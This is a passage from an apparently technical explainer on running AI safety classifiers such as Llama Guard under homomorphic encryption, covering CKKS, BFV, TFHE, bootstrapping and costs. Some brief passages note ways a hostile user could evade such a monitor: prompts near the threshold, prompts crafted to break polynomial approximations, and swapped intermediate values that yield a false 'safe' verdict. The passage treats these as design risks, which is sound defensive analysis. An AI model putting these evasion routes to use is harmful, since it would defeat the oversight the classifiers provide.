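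CKKS has no native support for functions such as division, exponentials and comparison, so programmers approximate them with polynomials over a limited range. Comparing a score with a threshold requires a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, which a polynomial can't do because it is continuous. *Measuring Computational Universality* notes that such approximations are never accurate around that point, although higher-degree polynomials narrow the inaccurate range but require more multiplications. A safety classifier could therefore give a prompt with a score very close to the threshold a verdict somewhere between "safe" and "harmful".

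### TFHE: small values and table lookups

Unlike BFV and CKKS, TFHE gives up packing, at least in its usual form, and makes the refresh fast enough to run at every step. The refresh also computes a function of the encrypted value by looking it up in a table.

The toy ciphertext decrypts to 304 before rounding. For any function *f*, a table with 1,000 positions can hold *f*(3) in positions 250 to 349, *f*(4) in positions 350 to 449, and so on. Position 304 gives *f*(3), as would 296 or 311 with a different error, so reading the table removes the error and applies the function at the same time.

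The server can't see the 304, so it rotates the table without knowing how far. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a table of four entries, 6, 7, 3 and 5. If the encrypted value is 2, the server rotates the table by two places, which brings the 3 to the front, and copies the front entry into a new ciphertext. Zama's *TFHE Deep Dive* explains that the server does this with an encrypted copy of each bit of the secret key. For each bit, it makes an encrypted choice between rotating the table by a certain amount and leaving it alone. After the last bit, the table has rotated by the right amount. The new ciphertext has a small error that doesn't depend on the error in the old one.

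If *f* returns 1 for values of at least 5 and 0 otherwise, a single lookup tests whether the encrypted value is at least 5. This makes TFHE well suited to operations such as comparison, which CKKS handles poorly.

Chillotti and colleagues ran a logic gate with its refresh in 13 milliseconds on one processor core, down from 690 for an earlier scheme. They also estimated that this was still about a billion times slower than the same operation without encryption. Larger numbers need several ciphertexts each. In Zama's software, each ciphertext typically holds two bits of the number and two spare bits for carrying. Folkerts and Tsoutsos list the resulting times for pairs of encrypted 64-bit numbers:

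| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Bitwise AND, OR, XOR | 17.8 ms |
| Testing equality | 50.9 ms |
| Comparing size | 102 ms |
| Adding or subtracting | 128 ms |
| Multiplying | 366 ms |
| Dividing | 8.83 s |

Multiplication in TFHE takes about three times as long as addition and roughly twenty times as long as a bitwise operation, whereas on an ordinary processor it is almost as fast as addition. TFHE would therefore be a poor choice for a language model layer with millions of multiplications.

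TFHE is well suited to decision trees, which make a series of comparisons, such as whether a prompt contains more than three suspicious terms. Folkerts and Tsoutsos report that classifiers made of many such trees run in seconds if their values have no more than 4 bits. They also mention that simple trees can do more if a language model first turns the text into numbers. If the user's device did this before encrypting, the server would need to run only the trees.

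Bit-level ciphers are another good match. ASCON, the cipher in *Proteus*, scrambles data with XOR, AND and NOT operations and by shifting bits around. Its substitution step, the least regular part, needs only 22 logic gates. When Fan and Vercauteren described BFV, the latest attempt to run the standard cipher AES under FHE had taken eight days for one encryption. Proteus takes about two minutes for a paragraph of text, which is much faster but still slow for a chatbot.

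### Throughput and latency

Packing improves throughput (the number of prompts a server can process in an hour) more than latency (the time one user waits), because an operation on a CKKS ciphertext takes as long with one slot in use as with all of them. Cheon and colleagues, for example, report a time of 0.19 milliseconds per slot for evaluating an approximation of the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. At that rate, a server could convert about 5,000 scores a second, but the whole operation took almost 0.8 seconds, and a user with a single score would wait that long.

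Lim and colleagues point out that a server can fill the slots with many prompts only if the users share a key or one user sends many prompts together. If every user holds their own key, the server has to process each person's ciphertexts separately. A bank that encrypts all its employees' prompts under one key could pack them together, but the first prompt in a batch would have to wait for the others to arrive. This delay matters less for a company checking last month's stored prompts.

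The alternative is to fill the slots with different parts of the same prompt, which shortens the wait for that prompt. This is harder to program, because combining values in different slots requires rotations, and every rotation takes time. For BERT-Base, a small language model often used to classify text, Lim and colleagues cite 100.55 seconds for Tricycle, a recent system of this type, and an average of 284 seconds per input for *MOAI*, which packs several inputs together. The systems also differ in other ways, so these figures don't show that batching is slower in general, but a monitor can evidently get competitive times without batching prompts.

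With TFHE, by contrast, running time rises with the number of values. Yu and colleagues measured this on softmax, a function that language models use to weight each earlier token. It takes the exponential of every score and divides each result by their total. With CKKS alone, softmax took 149 seconds for 512 scores and 150 seconds for about 8,000. PEGASUS, a system that uses TFHE for all such functions, took 69 seconds for 512 scores and 197 seconds for about 8,000.

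Some batching helps TFHE too, at least on graphics processors. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* that lookups ran most efficiently in groups of 192 to 320. Smaller groups left the processor partly idle, and larger ones overflowed its fast memory. These lookups can all come from a single prompt, so the server doesn't have to wait for other users' prompts.

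### Switching between schemes

A server can also use CKKS for one part of a computation and TFHE for another, without decrypting anything in between. *Activate Me!* (2025), a study of encrypted neural networks, explains that this is possible because both schemes rest on learning with errors. *Chameleon* (2024) sets out the steps for going from CKKS to TFHE and back:

1. The server moves the values from the slots of the CKKS ciphertext into the coefficients of its polynomial.
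2. It copies each coefficient into a separate TFHE ciphertext.
3. It looks up each value in a table.
4. It packs the results back into one CKKS ciphertext.

Switching used to be very slow. *Measuring Computational Universality* reports times of 43.8 seconds for 6-bit values and 162.7 seconds for 8-bit values, and that the time grows at least exponentially with the number of bits. Yu and colleagues found that using CKKS for all the multiplication and addition and TFHE for everything else can be slower than not switching at all. CKKS alone took 44.1 seconds to compute the exponentials and the division in a softmax over 1,024 scores. Doing both operations in TFHE took 57.9 seconds, because it needed a separate lookup for each exponential as well as the conversions.

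Moving only the division to TFHE reduced the time to 22.2 seconds. The 1,024 exponentials all fall within a narrow range, so CKKS can compute them together with a simple polynomial. The division uses a single total that can be very large or very small, so it would take a long series of multiplications in CKKS but only one lookup in TFHE. According to the paper's cost model, converting to TFHE and back takes about as much computation as one CKKS refresh. Switching is therefore most attractive when the server would have had to refresh the ciphertext anyway.

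Precision is the main difficulty. One TFHE table in this system has 2,048 entries, or about 11 bits of precision, which is too coarse for numbers that vary so widely. Yu and colleagues divide the range into four segments, give each its own table, and draw straight lines between the entries, which yields 12 to 19 bits. In tests on several language models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by an average of 1.4% with their method and 116% with PEGASUS, which uses single tables. Their system generated text 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as *Cachemir*, which uses CKKS throughout.

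The last step of a safety classifier resembles that division because it applies a function that CKKS handles badly to a single score. TFHE could compare the score with a threshold to within about 0.05% of the score's range using just one table of 2,048 entries. A designer could therefore run the neural network in CKKS and switch to TFHE only for the final comparison.

Newer methods may make switching less necessary. *Measuring Computational Universality* describes one that applies a lookup table to every value in a packed ciphertext while refreshing it. This method has the highest throughput of those compared, but one evaluation takes about a minute for 9-bit values and ten minutes for 12-bit values.

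### Why encrypted transformers mostly use CKKS

Most current language models, including Llama Guard, are transformers, a type of neural network that alternates between large matrix multiplications and functions such as softmax. Lim and colleagues call CKKS the primary scheme for modern machine learning, and nearly all encrypted transformers use it for at least the matrix multiplications. These consist of millions of multiplications and additions in a regular pattern, which can keep CKKS's slots full. Transformers also tolerate small errors. Lim and colleagues report that replacing softmax and similar functions with polynomials reduces accuracy only slightly.

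BFV could do the matrix multiplications too. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes a method that works in either scheme, approximately in CKKS, with a small error, and exactly in BFV. But the steps between the matrix multiplications involve fractions and functions that BFV can't easily compute. Its slow refresh is also a serious drawback in a computation as long as a transformer's, which has dozens of layers, and its exactness adds little because the original model already rounds its numbers.

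TFHE works best on numbers of only a few bits, which is too little precision for some parts of a transformer. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-2, an older language model, with its functions limited to 4 bits. The normal perplexity was 24.36. It rose to 888 with 4-bit softmax and to 16,275 with 4-bit layer normalisation, which keeps the values in each layer to a similar size. Even after the model was trained to work with 4 bits in all these functions, its perplexity was 1,268. Using 4 bits in the matrix multiplications alone raised it only to between 26 and 29, so the parts of a transformer for which TFHE's lookups would be most useful are also the parts that most need precision. More precise lookups exist, but an older method needs 69,905 refreshes to look up one 20-bit value and takes about 20 seconds on a graphics processor. Chen and colleagues use a method that needs less computation, but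 they still use CKKS for the matrix multiplications.

Habit and available software also influence the choice of scheme. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a team that considered TFHE tools but kept a CKKS program it had already tested. The team calls this an engineering choice and says it doesn't prove that CKKS is the only workable scheme. Its system also avoids the hardest part of encrypted computation, because the server does only the matrix multiplications and the data's owner computes the other functions on unencrypted values.

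CKKS suits a safety classifier better than it suits a chatbot. Yu and colleagues distinguish prefill, in which a model processes the whole prompt at once, from decoding, in which it produces an answer one token at a time. Prefill has hundreds or thousands of tokens to fill the slots, while decoding leaves many of them empty. In *Cachemir*, the functions that CKKS handles badly also take up more than 70% of the decoding time. A chatbot must decode every token of its answer, but Llama Guard's score is the probability of its first output token, which is available as soon as prefill ends.

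## The noise budget and bootstrapping

The small errors that make BFV, CKKS and TFHE secure also limit how much computation a server can do on a ciphertext. Additions and multiplications increase the error, and once it is too large, the key holder decrypts a wrong answer. A designer can either choose a modulus large enough to absorb the error of the whole computation or have the server refresh ciphertexts along the way, called bootstrapping. A classifier as deep as Llama Guard needs bootstrapping, though a simple keyword filter can run without it.

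### How the error grows

The toy cipher has a scale of 100, so decryption is correct as long as the error stays below 50. Suppose the error in a fresh ciphertext is never more than 4. The sum of twelve fresh ciphertexts has an error of at most 48, which is safe, but the sum of thirteen could have an error of 52. Real errors are random and partly cancel out, so the error in a long sum is usually smaller than this worst case.

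Multiplication uses up the margin much faster, because each message multiplies the other's error. For messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ with errors *e*₁ and *e*₂, the product at the old scale is

(100*m*₁ + *e*₁)(100*m*₂ + *e*₂) / 100 = 100*m*₁*m*₂ + *m*₁*e*₂ + *m*₂*e*₁ + *e*₁*e*₂/100.

In the earlier example, 304 times 202 came to 614.08 after division by 100. Multiplication turned the errors of 4 and 2 into an error of 14, whereas addition would have given 6. Multiplying the result by an encrypted 1 should change nothing, but if that 1 has an error of 4, the result's error rises to 39, and a second such multiplication raises it to 64. The key holder then sees 664 and rounds it to 7 instead of 6.

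For BFV, the *noise budget* is the number of times the error could still double before decryption fails. Decryption works while the error is below *q*/2*t*, where *q* is the modulus and *t* is the number at which messages wrap around, so

noise budget = log₂(*q*/2*t*) − log₂|*e*|.

In the toy cipher, *q*/2*t* is 50. A fresh ciphertext with an error of 4 has a budget of 3.6 bits, which falls to 1.8 bits after the first multiplication and 0.4 bits after the second. A third multiplication exceeds the remaining budget.

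In real BFV, each multiplication uses roughly log₂*t* + log₂*N* bits of the noise budget, where *N* is the number of coefficients in each polynomial. The keyword filter described earlier, with *t* = 65,537, needs 16 squarings in a row. If *N* is 32,768, each squaring uses about 31 bits, so all 16 use about 500.

CKKS users count levels instead of bits. The modulus is a product of primes, most of them about as large as the scale, and each rescaling divides by one prime and drops it. A ciphertext with 18 primes has 17 levels, enough for 17 successive multiplications. Parallel multiplications share a level, and additions and rotations use none. Multiplying by the classifier's unencrypted weights also uses a level. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (Garimella, Neda and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of multiplying a matrix by an encrypted vector: working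 row by row uses two levels, while working along the matrix's diagonals uses one.

The server can see how many levels a ciphertext has left, but it can't measure the error without the secret key. So the designer has to work out in advance how large the error could become and leave enough room for it.

### Modulus, ring dimension and security

A larger modulus leaves more room for the error to grow. It also makes the original error smaller relative to the modulus, which makes the underlying equations easier for an attacker to solve. To keep the scheme secure, the designer has to use polynomials with more coefficients. Cryptographers call the number of coefficients, *N*, the ring dimension.

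Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues (2026), in *High Throughput Meets Low Latency*, apply the following limits for 128-bit security, which means that the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps:

| Ring dimension *N* | CKKS slots | Largest modulus |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 430 bits |
| 32,768 | 16,384 | 868 bits |
| 65,536 | 32,768 | 1,747 bits |
| 131,072 | 65,536 | 3,523 bits |

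The keyword filter's 500 bits are too many for a ring dimension of 16,384 but fit comfortably at 32,768. The evaluation keys need extra primes that count towards the limit, which leaves less of the modulus for computation. In the largest CKKS setting that Agulló-Domingo and colleagues tested, these extra primes made up 15 of the 63.

Every level also makes a ciphertext larger. At a ring dimension of 65,536, a ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, and software usually stores each coefficient as a separate 8-byte number for every prime. Each level therefore adds about a megabyte, and a ciphertext with 17 levels takes up about 19 megabytes. Every addition or multiplication processes all of it. When Garimella and colleagues multiplied two encrypted matrices from the attention step of GPT-2, with 64 tokens of text, it took between 67 and 172 seconds, depending on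 the level. They also found that the processor spent much of its time waiting for memory, since it performed only about 0.1 integer operations for every byte it moved.

A deeper computation therefore takes longer, both because it has more steps and because the early steps work on ciphertexts that still have the levels needed later. If the modulus passes the limit in the table, *N* has to double, which roughly doubles the work of every operation. Because extra levels slow down operations, servers discard the ones they don't need. When Min and colleagues run GradSafe, which has to store many intermediate values, they drop each stored ciphertext to a low level to save memory and refresh it when they need it again.

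The limits can also be used to check published timings. Fan and colleagues use a ring dimension of 65,536 with a chain of 37 levels and primes of 59 or 60 bits. These primes total about 2,200 bits, well above the 1,747 allowed, even without the extra primes for the evaluation keys. A version with 128-bit security would need either longer polynomials or fewer levels between refreshes, so their running times are probably somewhat optimistic.

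### A level budget for a safety classifier

In CKKS, a neural network's functions become polynomials, and a polynomial of degree *d* needs at least ⌈log₂(*d* + 1)⌉ levels, where the brackets mean rounding up. With one level, the server can compute *ax* + *b*. With two, it can reach degree 3, because

*ax*³ + *bx*² + *cx* + *d* = *x*²(*ax* + *b*) + (*cx* + *d*).

It computes *x*² and the two brackets in parallel at the first level, then multiplies *x*² by *ax* + *b* at the second level. Each further level roughly doubles the maximum degree, to 7, 15, 31 and so on.

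Min and colleagues have 17 levels available after each refresh. They approximate SiLU, the activation function in Llama models, with a polynomial of degree 127. To compare the classifier's score with a threshold, they apply polynomials of degrees 15, 27 and 29 one after another, so the levels add up. The minimum is not always achievable in practice. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues give the number of levels required by the Paterson–Stockmeyer method, a standard way to evaluate polynomials with few multiplications:

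| Step | Minimum levels | Levels with Paterson–Stockmeyer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, degree 127 | 7 | 8 |
| Comparison, degree 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Comparison, degree 27 | 5 | 5 |
| Comparison, degree 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Whole comparison | 14 | 16 |

The activation is part of a longer step in which a Llama model multiplies its data by a weight matrix, applies SiLU, multiplies the result by a second set of values and then multiplies by another weight matrix. The three multiplications use one level each, so the step takes at least 10 of the 17 levels. That leaves at most 7, too few for a comparison, so the server has to refresh the score first.

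The comparison then uses at least 14 of the 17 new levels, and applying the gate uses one more. That leaves at most two levels, or none with the Paterson–Stockmeyer figures. A sharper comparison, with higher-degree polynomials, would probably require another refresh.

Accepting a less accurate activation saves levels. Fan and colleagues allowed more error in SiLU, which reduced its average depth in Llama-3-8B from 6.2 levels per layer to 4.8. This also cut the activation's running time from 0.36 to 0.15 seconds in the layer they measured.

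### Decrypting without seeing the message

Gentry's 2009 scheme solved the problem of growing errors with an idea that all three schemes still use. Decryption removes the error from a ciphertext, but the server must not decrypt. Because decryption is itself a computation on the ciphertext and the secret key, a homomorphic scheme can run it with both inputs encrypted.

The user therefore gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key as part of the evaluation keys. When a ciphertext has little budget left, the server runs the decryption procedure on it using the encrypted key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message. Decryption removes the old error, so the new ciphertext has only the error that the procedure added.

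Gentry extends the analogy of the jeweller's glovebox to explain this. Suppose the gloves become too stiff to use after a minute. The jeweller puts the key to the first box inside a second box. When the first pair of gloves stiffens, the worker pushes the first box into the second through a one-way slot, unlocks it there and continues working with fresh gloves.

Bootstrapping works only if decryption leaves enough of the noise budget for at least one more multiplication. Otherwise the server couldn't make progress between refreshes. It also usually requires assuming that it is safe to publish the secret key encrypted under itself. Cryptographers know of no attack that exploits this in the schemes described here, but they haven't proved that it is safe assuming only that learning with errors is hard.

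### Refreshing a CKKS ciphertext

In CKKS, the aim is to restore levels, and the error never disappears completely. The original procedure has four steps:

1. **Raise the modulus.** The server reinterprets the ciphertext as one with a much larger modulus. In the toy cipher, the pair (123, 165) decrypts to −696, which wraps around at 1,000 to give 304. If the arithmetic wraps around at 1,000,000 instead, the −696 stays −696, which is 304 minus 1,000. The ciphertext now has room for more multiplications, but its message is off by an unknown multiple of 1,000.
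2. **Move the coefficients into the slots.** In a real ciphertext, every coefficient of the polynomial is off by its own multiple of the old modulus. The server can apply a function only to values in slots, so it moves the coefficients there with a series of matrix multiplications.
3. **Remove the multiples.** The server needs a function that ignores multiples of the old modulus. A sine wave repeats at regular intervals, and close to zero it is almost a straight line. If the toy message were 10 and the first step had turned it into −990, then (1,000/2π) × sin(2π × −990/1,000) would give 9.993. A polynomial stands in for the sine.
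4. **Move the values back.** Another series of matrix multiplications returns them to their original places.

Agulló-Domingo and colleagues use a variant that starts with the fourth step, but the parts are the same.

The sine works only for messages that are small compared with the old modulus. For the toy message, it returns 150 instead of 304. Designers usually leave a gap of eight to ten bits between the message and the modulus, which wastes precision. A newer method replaces the sine with a longer series that stays accurate over half of each interval, so the gap can be much smaller.

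Bootstrapping also uses many of the levels it creates. In the largest setting in the study, the modulus has 48 primes, but only 24 levels are left after a refresh. Moving values between coefficients and slots takes nine levels in total, and removing the multiples takes most of the other levels used.

The polynomial covers only a limited range of multiples, and if one falls outside that range, the result is meaningless. A sparse secret key, which consists mostly of zeros, keeps the multiples small but is easier to attack, and cryptographers have repeatedly revised their estimates of how secure such keys are. Newer systems therefore switch to a sparse key just before the first step and switch back afterwards. With this method, the probability of failure in the study is below 2⁻¹²⁸, which is negligible.

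These are its times for an ordinary refresh, on a 36-core Intel server processor and on an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor (GPU):

| Values refreshed | Levels left | Precision | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 | 7.4 bits | 323 ms | 4.8 ms |
| 32,768 | 10 | about 16.7 bits | 1,183 ms | 27.4 ms |
| 65,536 | 24 | 28.5 bits | 4,180 ms | 98.8 ms |

The quickest refresh is poorly suited to a neural network, because the server would have to repeat it after every multiplication. The slowest setting takes only about a fifth as long as the quickest per value and per level. The quickest setting also gives only 7.4 bits of precision, which is an error of about one part in 170. Only the two slower settings meet the 12 bits that Fan and colleagues took as their starting target for the functions in Llama-3-8B.

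*Cerium* (2025), a system that divides encrypted computations among several GPUs, completed a refresh in 7.5 milliseconds on off-the-shelf hardware. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues report that this used eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, that a single B200 took 14.5 milliseconds, and that the refresh left 18 levels with about 20 bits of precision. The South Korean company CryptoLab advertises 6.97 milliseconds on one consumer GPU but hasn't disclosed how its software achieves this.

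A large model needs many refreshes, so small errors could accumulate. Fan and colleagues measured an error of about 0.0001 at a typical refresh, well below the errors of 0.001 to 0.02 that they allow in the polynomials. They have not yet reported how accurately the fully encrypted model predicts text, so we can't infer much from this comparison about the combined effect over 32 layers. The evidence is better for safety classifiers. The encrypted guardrails that Min and colleagues tested gave the same decision as the unencrypted versions for 99.7% of prompts.

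### How much of the running time is bootstrapping?

Lim and colleagues say that bootstrapping is frequently the main bottleneck in encrypted language models. Measurements on smaller networks support this. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) reports that bootstrapping took 62% to 85% of the time in three image classifiers run with Orion, a tool that converts ordinary neural networks to CKKS.

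Garimella and colleagues used the same tool for part of a GPT-2 layer. Removing the activation function, a polynomial of degree 127, cut that part's running time from 62.2 seconds to 14.9 seconds, because the server no longer had to evaluate the polynomial or refresh the ciphertext beforehand. It also made the model worse, raising its perplexity from 2.69 to 3.38, so designers can't simply leave such functions out.

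In Fan and colleagues' system, however, refreshes took only 2.3 of the 11.1 seconds for a typical layer of Llama-3-8B, because their GPU refreshes ciphertexts quickly and the model's matrices are much larger than GPT-2's. The oversized modulus probably also helps, since it allows more computation between refreshes. Faster bootstrapping alone would therefore bring only a limited speedup to a classifier based on an 8-billion-parameter model.

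The number of ciphertexts the server has to refresh also depends on where in a layer it refreshes them. Llama-3-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers for most of a layer but with 14,336 around the activation function. For a 128-token prompt, the narrower data fills 16 ciphertexts with 32,768 slots each, and the wider data fills 56. Fan and colleagues refresh at the end of each layer, where the data is narrow, and add refreshes inside a few layers whose softmax function needs more levels.

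### Refreshing with a table lookup

TFHE's table lookup is also a form of decryption under encryption, because the server uses the encrypted key to rotate the table. Every lookup resets the error, so the designer doesn't have to plan levels and only needs to keep the error from the few additions between lookups within the budget.

A successful lookup loses no precision. A lookup fails if the error has grown large enough to select a neighbouring entry that belongs to a different message. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues timed Zama's TFHE software with settings that allow a failure probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ or 2⁻⁶⁴ per lookup. At 2⁻⁴⁰, a computation with a billion lookups would have a lookup fail in about one of every 1,100 runs. That might be acceptable for a monitor whose classifier makes mistakes far more often.

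CKKS can now look up values in a table during a refresh as well. After the first two steps, the server computes a function that repeats at regular intervals and passes through all the entries of the table. These are the times for both schemes, on the same processors as before:

| Size of value | TFHE on CPU, one value | TFHE on GPU, one value | CKKS on GPU, many values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 4.9 ms | 2.5 ms | 5.1 ms for 16,384 |
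| 4 bits | 8.1 ms | 4.6 ms | 12.7 ms for 32,768 |
| 6 bits | 36.4 ms | 18.7 ms | 23.0 ms for 32,768 |
| 8 bits | 523 ms | – | 35.5 ms for 65,536 |
| 12 bits | – | – | 88.7 ms for 65,536 |

A dash means Zama's software offers no single lookup of that size on that hardware. A year earlier, *Measuring Computational Universality* reported ten minutes for a packed lookup of 12-bit values, so this is a large improvement. The CKKS lookups in the table leave no levels for further multiplications and fail with probability below 2⁻⁴⁰.

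On an ordinary processor, TFHE is still 8 to 28 times as fast as CKKS for single values of up to 6 bits. It is also faster for most small single values on the B200, a data-centre GPU. On the RTX PRO 6000, CKKS is slightly faster even for one value. Whether it makes sense to switch to TFHE for a classifier's final comparison therefore depends on the hardware.

The same technique works for real numbers, so a server can apply an activation function while it refreshes a ciphertext. In the middle setting above, an ordinary refresh takes 27.4 milliseconds, and one that also computes the sigmoid function takes 30.9. Both leave 10 levels. SiLU is *x* times the sigmoid of *x*, so it would need one more multiplication instead of a polynomial that uses seven or eight levels.

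Combining the refresh with the activation would require the server to refresh where the data is wide. With 128 tokens, the 56 combined refreshes would take about 1.7 seconds per layer. Sixteen ordinary refreshes would take 0.4 seconds, and the activation takes only 0.15 seconds in Fan and colleagues' work, though on a different GPU. Combining the two steps is therefore worthwhile mainly if the levels it saves let the server skip another refresh.

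### Why BFV usually runs without a refresh

Bootstrapping in CKKS can use a polynomial that only approximates the last part of decryption, because CKKS messages are already approximate. BFV has to round exactly, which requires a polynomial whose degree rises steeply with the size of the messages. This explains the refresh times of seconds to hours mentioned earlier. Most designers avoid bootstrapping by choosing a modulus large enough for the whole computation, as in the keyword filter.

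The new CKKS lookups offer a way around this for small numbers. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues encrypt whole numbers in the same form as BFV with one number in each coefficient. They convert the ciphertext to CKKS for the lookup, then convert the result back. A table that maps every number to itself would refresh the ciphertext. In their tests, the method works for messages of up to 12 bits, so it doesn't cover the keyword filter, whose numbers go up to 65,536 and are stored in slots rather than coefficients.

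### Letting the user do the refresh

The server can avoid bootstrapping by sending intermediate results back to the key holder, who decrypts, re-encrypts and returns them. In Biswas and colleagues' system, the user's device also computes the activation functions on the decrypted values, so the server doesn't need to approximate them with polynomials. The system classified images 1.5 to 10.5 times as fast as Orion, but the user had to stay online and exchange up to 499 megabytes for one image.

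The approach works for a bank that sends its own encrypted prompts to a security vendor, because the bank wants a correct verdict. It works poorly for monitoring users who may be hostile. A user with a harmful prompt could replace the intermediate values with those of a harmless one, and the server would calculate a verdict of "safe". An attacker could also use the values to help reconstruct the classifier and practise against it. Biswas and colleagues shuffle the values before sending them out, which makes reconstruction harder but doesn't stop a user from returning false ones.

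### Hardware accelerators

The improvements measured so far come mostly from GPUs. In the tests by Agulló-Domingo and colleagues, GPUs refreshed ciphertexts 26 to 78 times as fast as the 36-core processor. Part of the gain came from reducing the time spent starting tasks. A refresh consists of 2,000 to 3,300 small tasks, and at the smaller settings, starting them could take longer than running them on the GPU. Recording the whole sequence once and replaying it cut one refresh from 16.5 to 7.2 milliseconds. Lower precision also helps, because GPUs multiply 32-bit numbers directly but have to build 64-bit multiplications from several smaller ones.

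Memory remains a constraint. The evaluation keys and other fixed data for one medium-sized configuration took up 6.9 gigabytes, and the largest setting did not fit on a consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Researchers have also designed chips specifically for FHE, but the fastest published times for these chips come from simulations. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues cite refresh times of 1.38 milliseconds for FAST and 0.915 milliseconds for WHET, both at a ring dimension of 65,536, and note that no such chips are commercially available. GPUs have caught up with some of the older designs. *Cerium* matched the figures for the CraterLake chip and came within a factor of 4.4 of Cinnamon, a design that combines several chips.

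By a rough calculation, refreshing ciphertexts is still far too slow for live filtering. Min and colleagues pad each prompt to 2,048 tokens, including Llama Guard's instructions. At 4,096 numbers per token, a prompt fills 256 ciphertexts. Refreshing each one just once per layer would take 8,192 refreshes over the model's 32 layers. At 14.5 milliseconds per refresh, one B200 would need about two minutes, while Cloudflare allows two seconds for a check. The simulated WHET chip would still need 7.5 seconds.

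Encrypting less text would help more than any of these chips. Llama Guard's instructions are not secret, so the server can process any that come before the user's message without encryption. Fan and colleagues mention a system for Llama-2-7B that encrypts only the last 128 tokens of a 4,096-token input. With 128 encrypted tokens, Llama Guard would need 512 refreshes, which would take about 7.4 seconds on one B200. Several GPUs could split the refreshes, since each ciphertext can be refreshed separately. Most of the remaining time would then go to the matrix multiplications.

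## Rewriting a classifier as additions, multiplications and rotations

A CKKS server can add, multiply and rotate encrypted numbers. A safety classifier also looks tokens up in a table, takes exponentials, divides and compares, so the designer has to build a substitute for each of those steps from the three available operations. The substitutes are accurate for ordinary text but may be inaccurate for a prompt written to break them.

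### From text to encrypted numbers

The user's device first cuts the prompt into tokens. Garimella and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which turns "fully homomorphic encryption" into four tokens numbered 2759, 3488, 46374 and 15835. The model then replaces each token with an embedding, which is a row of 768 numbers from a table with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary.

Lim and colleagues note that in most existing systems, the device looks up the token embeddings itself and encrypts the result. A 128-token prompt becomes 98,304 numbers, which fill three ciphertexts of 32,768 slots. But the device needs a copy of the embedding table, which in GPT-2 contains about 39 million of the model's 125 million parameters. Garimella and colleagues object that the table is part of the model and that the server should do the lookup under encryption.

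Min and colleagues keep the table on the server by using one-hot vectors. The device represents each token as a long list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary, and encrypts the list. When the server multiplies the list by the table, the result is the token's row. With GPT-2's vocabulary, 128 tokens would fill 197 ciphertexts instead of three. Each ciphertext must be at least about two megabytes to leave a level for the multiplication, so the device would upload roughly 400 megabytes instead of six. The device could encrypt just the token numbers, but the server would then need an encrypted lookup in a table of 50,257 entries, far more than the 12-bit lookups described earlier can handle.

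The extra upload protects nothing for Llama Guard, because Meta publishes the model's weights. A company with a secret classifier has more reason to withhold the table.

The device can also do much more than the lookup. In *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model*, Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025) have it run a public model, while the server works on encrypted data and applies only the company's private additions to the model. They warn that an attacker can work out the weights of a simple linear layer by changing the input and watching the output. For a layer with 768 weights and one constant, 769 well-chosen queries with exact answers would be enough. To prevent this, they disguise the layer so that recovering the weights is as hard as solving learning with errors.

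### A classifier with 768 weights

Suppose the device runs a public model that turns the whole prompt into a single embedding *x* of 768 numbers. The company has trained a logistic classifier with 768 weights *w* and a constant *b*. Its score is *w*·*x* + *b*, and the logistic function converts this into a probability that the prompt is harmless.

1. The device puts the 768 numbers into slots, adds 256 zeros to make 1,024, and encrypts them.
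2. The server multiplies the ciphertext by the weights, slot by slot.
3. It rotates the result by 512 places and adds it to itself, then does the same with 256, 128 and so on down to 1. The first slot now contains the sum.
4. It adds *b*.

Computing the score takes one multiplication, ten rotations, eleven additions and one level. The server can leave out the logistic function because it always rises with the score. A probability above 0.9, for example, means a score above 2.2, which the key holder can check after decrypting. If the server has to make the comparison itself, it needs at least 14 more levels, and the comparison accounts for nearly all the computation.

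A ciphertext with 32,768 slots can hold 32 copies of the embedding, so the server can multiply each of 13 copies by the weights for a different hazard category and get all 13 scores from the same eleven multiplications and rotations.

### Multiplying by a matrix

A layer of a neural network computes many such sums at once, one for each row of a weight matrix. Handling a 768 × 768 matrix row by row would take 7,680 rotations, plus a second level to collect the results. Encrypted systems usually work along the matrix's diagonals instead:

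*Ax* = *D*₀ ⊙ *x* + *D*₁ ⊙ rot₁(*x*) + *D*₂ ⊙ rot₂(*x*) + …

⊙ means multiplying slot by slot, rot₁ rotates by one place, and *D*₁ is the diagonal that starts one column to the right and wraps around at the edge. For example, the matrix could have rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and *x* could be (1, 0, 2).

| Diagonal | Rotated *x* | Product |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5, 9) | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 18) |
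| (2, 6, 7) | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 12, 7) |
| (3, 4, 8) | (2, 1, 0) | (6, 4, 0) |

The products add up to the correct answer, (7, 16, 25), and the calculation uses one level. The 768 × 768 matrix would still need 767 rotations, but the server can avoid most of them by preparing 24 rotated copies of *x*, using them to form 32 partial sums, and rotating each partial sum into place. This method, called baby-step giant-step, takes about 54 rotations. For one weight matrix in Llama 3, Garimella and colleagues count 272 rotations with this method and 24,579 with the row method.

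### Attention and packing

In a transformer, the attention step lets each token draw on others. The server multiplies the encrypted data by three weight matrices to get queries *Q*, keys *K* and values *V*, and then computes

Softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*,

where *d* is the length of each key. *QK*ᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights determine how much of each token's value to mix in.

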